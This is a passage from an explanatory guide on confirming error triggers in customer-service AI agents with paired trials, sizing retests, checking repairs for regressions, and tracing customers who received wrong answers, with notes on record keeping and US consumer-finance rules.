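Probing can confirm that a weakness exists without identifying its trigger. If the model fails on 20 new questions that begin with "how long", the cause might be those words or something else the questions share.

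### Confirming a trigger with paired trials

A paired trial compares two versions of a conversation that differ only in the suspected trigger. The retailer could copy a conversation about a gift-card refund, change the payment record to a bank card, and run both versions on a test copy of its systems. Meng's test of the digital receptionist used the same design, changing only the language. Meng treats a difference between languages as a reason for human review, not as proof.

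Staff have to rerun both the original conversation and the changed one. Suppose they take one of agent C's failed gift-card conversations, change the payment method, and get the right answer. This is weak evidence that the payment method caused the failure, because the unchanged conversation would also have succeeded 40% of the time. Almost any change would appear to fix one of the agent's scattered errors.

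Changing only one thing can be difficult. If staff replace the words "gift card" in the message but leave the payment record alone, the trigger may still be present in the record. The right answer may also differ between the two versions, so graders need the correct rule for each. It helps to run the versions in random order on the same servers, and to test both removing the trigger from failed conversations and adding it to successful ones.

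A large effect can be detected with few trials. If the payment method made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that failed in a pair with only one failure. Across six such pairs, the chance that the same version would fail every time, whether the gift-card one or the other, would be about 3% (2 × 0.5⁶). Agent C gets 60% of gift-card questions wrong and almost no others, so 12 pairs have an 84% chance of including at least six in which only the gift-card version fails.

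For smaller effects, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. Write p₁ for the error rate with the trigger and p₂ for the rate without it:

runs of each version ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rate with the trigger | Error rate without it | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% | 12 (from the calculation above) |
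| 10% | 0.4% | about 80 |
| 5% | 0.4% | about 190 |
| 2% | 0.4% | about 720 |

These runs should come from many different conversations. Running one pair 190 times would show whether the gift card matters in that conversation, but perhaps not in others. If the trigger is a combination, as in the currency example, staff need to run all four versions. Changing the currency alone would help Irish customers who paid in pounds but harm those who paid in euros.

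After staff confirm that gift cards trigger the errors, they still need to find the fault, which could be in the help page, the refund tool or an instruction in the prompt. They can use the same method, this time keeping the gift card in every conversation and replacing one suspected part at a time.

### Retesting after the repair

A few trials are enough to show that a repair has had some effect. If agent C still got 60% of gift-card questions wrong, the probability of five right answers in a row would be about 1% (0.4⁵). Showing that few errors remain takes more trials. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, staff need 59 right answers in a row on different gift-card questions.

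They also have to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Suppose a new instruction removes agent C's 60 daily gift-card errors but raises the error rate on 300 daily questions about delivery charges from 0.4% to 20%. That adds about 59 errors a day, so the overall rate hardly changes.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues for retesting by slice because an overall score doesn't show which behaviour has changed, and a single failed test may be chance. The paper's program divides a test set into slices of similar tasks that the old version of the agent mostly passed or mostly failed. After a change, it runs a few tasks from each slice and compares the agent's behaviour with the old version's, for example how it moves between exploring, editing and testing. It then ranks the slices by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them, so that testers can start with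 the most likely ones.

They tried this on agents that fix software bugs. The ranking found affected slices sooner than a random order did, on every data set and with every testing budget. But a random order is easy to beat. The signals would also need redesigning for customer service, where the retailer might count clarifying questions, repeated tool calls or requests to speak to a person.

Old errors can also return when the software changes, as Anthropic's compiler bug did in 2025. Meng's system guards against this by storing each confirmed failure with its input, language, software run and repair status, and adding it to a set of tests for later versions. The retailer could likewise keep the gift-card conversations as a permanent test, with staff updating the expected answers whenever the rule changes.

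Pioneer Agent tests each new model on both the latest set of failures and the previous one, and normally rejects any that gets more than two previously correct answers wrong. In the CLINC150 test, adding 17 training examples to correct the last failures lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system went back to the earlier model. A fixed limit of two would be too strict for an agent that makes random errors. Even with no changes, agent A would get more than two wrong about a third of the time if it reran 198 conversations it had previously got right. A company can rerun the failed tests several times before deciding whether to reject the new version.

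### Finding the other affected customers

Correcting the page doesn't help people who have already had a wrong answer. In ten days, agent C misinforms about 600 gift-card customers, but staff who review 500 random conversations a day would see only about 30 of them.

Once staff know the trigger, they can look for the other customers it affected. They first need to find out when the old page became wrong and when the correction took effect everywhere. They can then use payment records to list everyone who asked about a gift-card refund in that period, about 1,000 people in this case. Searching transcripts for "gift card" would miss customers who never used those words.

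Staff next need to find out which of the 1,000 customers got a wrong answer. They need the replies the agent sent, because it might answer differently if the question were rerun. If a judge model with the correct rule detects 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones, it will find 480 of the 600 affected customers and flag 20 others. The retailer could instead write to all 1,000, which would reach the 120 customers the judge missed but would also send a correction to 400 people who didn't need one. Writing to everyone is probably better if the correction is harmless.

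Wrong payments are easier to find than wrong statements. If the refund tool miscounted gift cards, the retailer can recalculate every refund from its records and compare the results with what it paid, without reading any conversations. In either case, staff should look for copies of the error in stored answers, the agent's memory and training data. Some people may have read the outdated help page without speaking to the agent, so a notice on the page would help too.

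All this depends on the company having kept the records. Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's misleading words 89 days after the conversation with Moffatt. By then, a company that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have lost those from about the first two-thirds of that period. Keeping everything longer creates privacy risks, but a company could keep a smaller record of the topic, payment method, software version, documents used and answer given.

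According to the legal commentary on Mondaq, the law may require companies to do some of this work and sometimes to preserve evidence. The commentary doesn't describe a general rule requiring every company to search for all affected customers.

The commentary also describes a kind of error that a search for false statements would miss. A bank customer might tell a chatbot, "That transfer was not mine", and get a polite and accurate reply, but the message never reaches the fraud department. Regulation E, an American rule on electronic transfers, requires a bank to begin a set procedure when it receives a qualifying spoken or written notice. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's terms.

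Under Regulation Z, a customer disputing a billing error on a credit account must generally send written notice to a particular address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that it has opened a dispute, the customer could miss that deadline. A lender looking for affected customers should therefore search for messages that reported a problem as well as for wrong answers, and start with the customers whose deadlines are closest.
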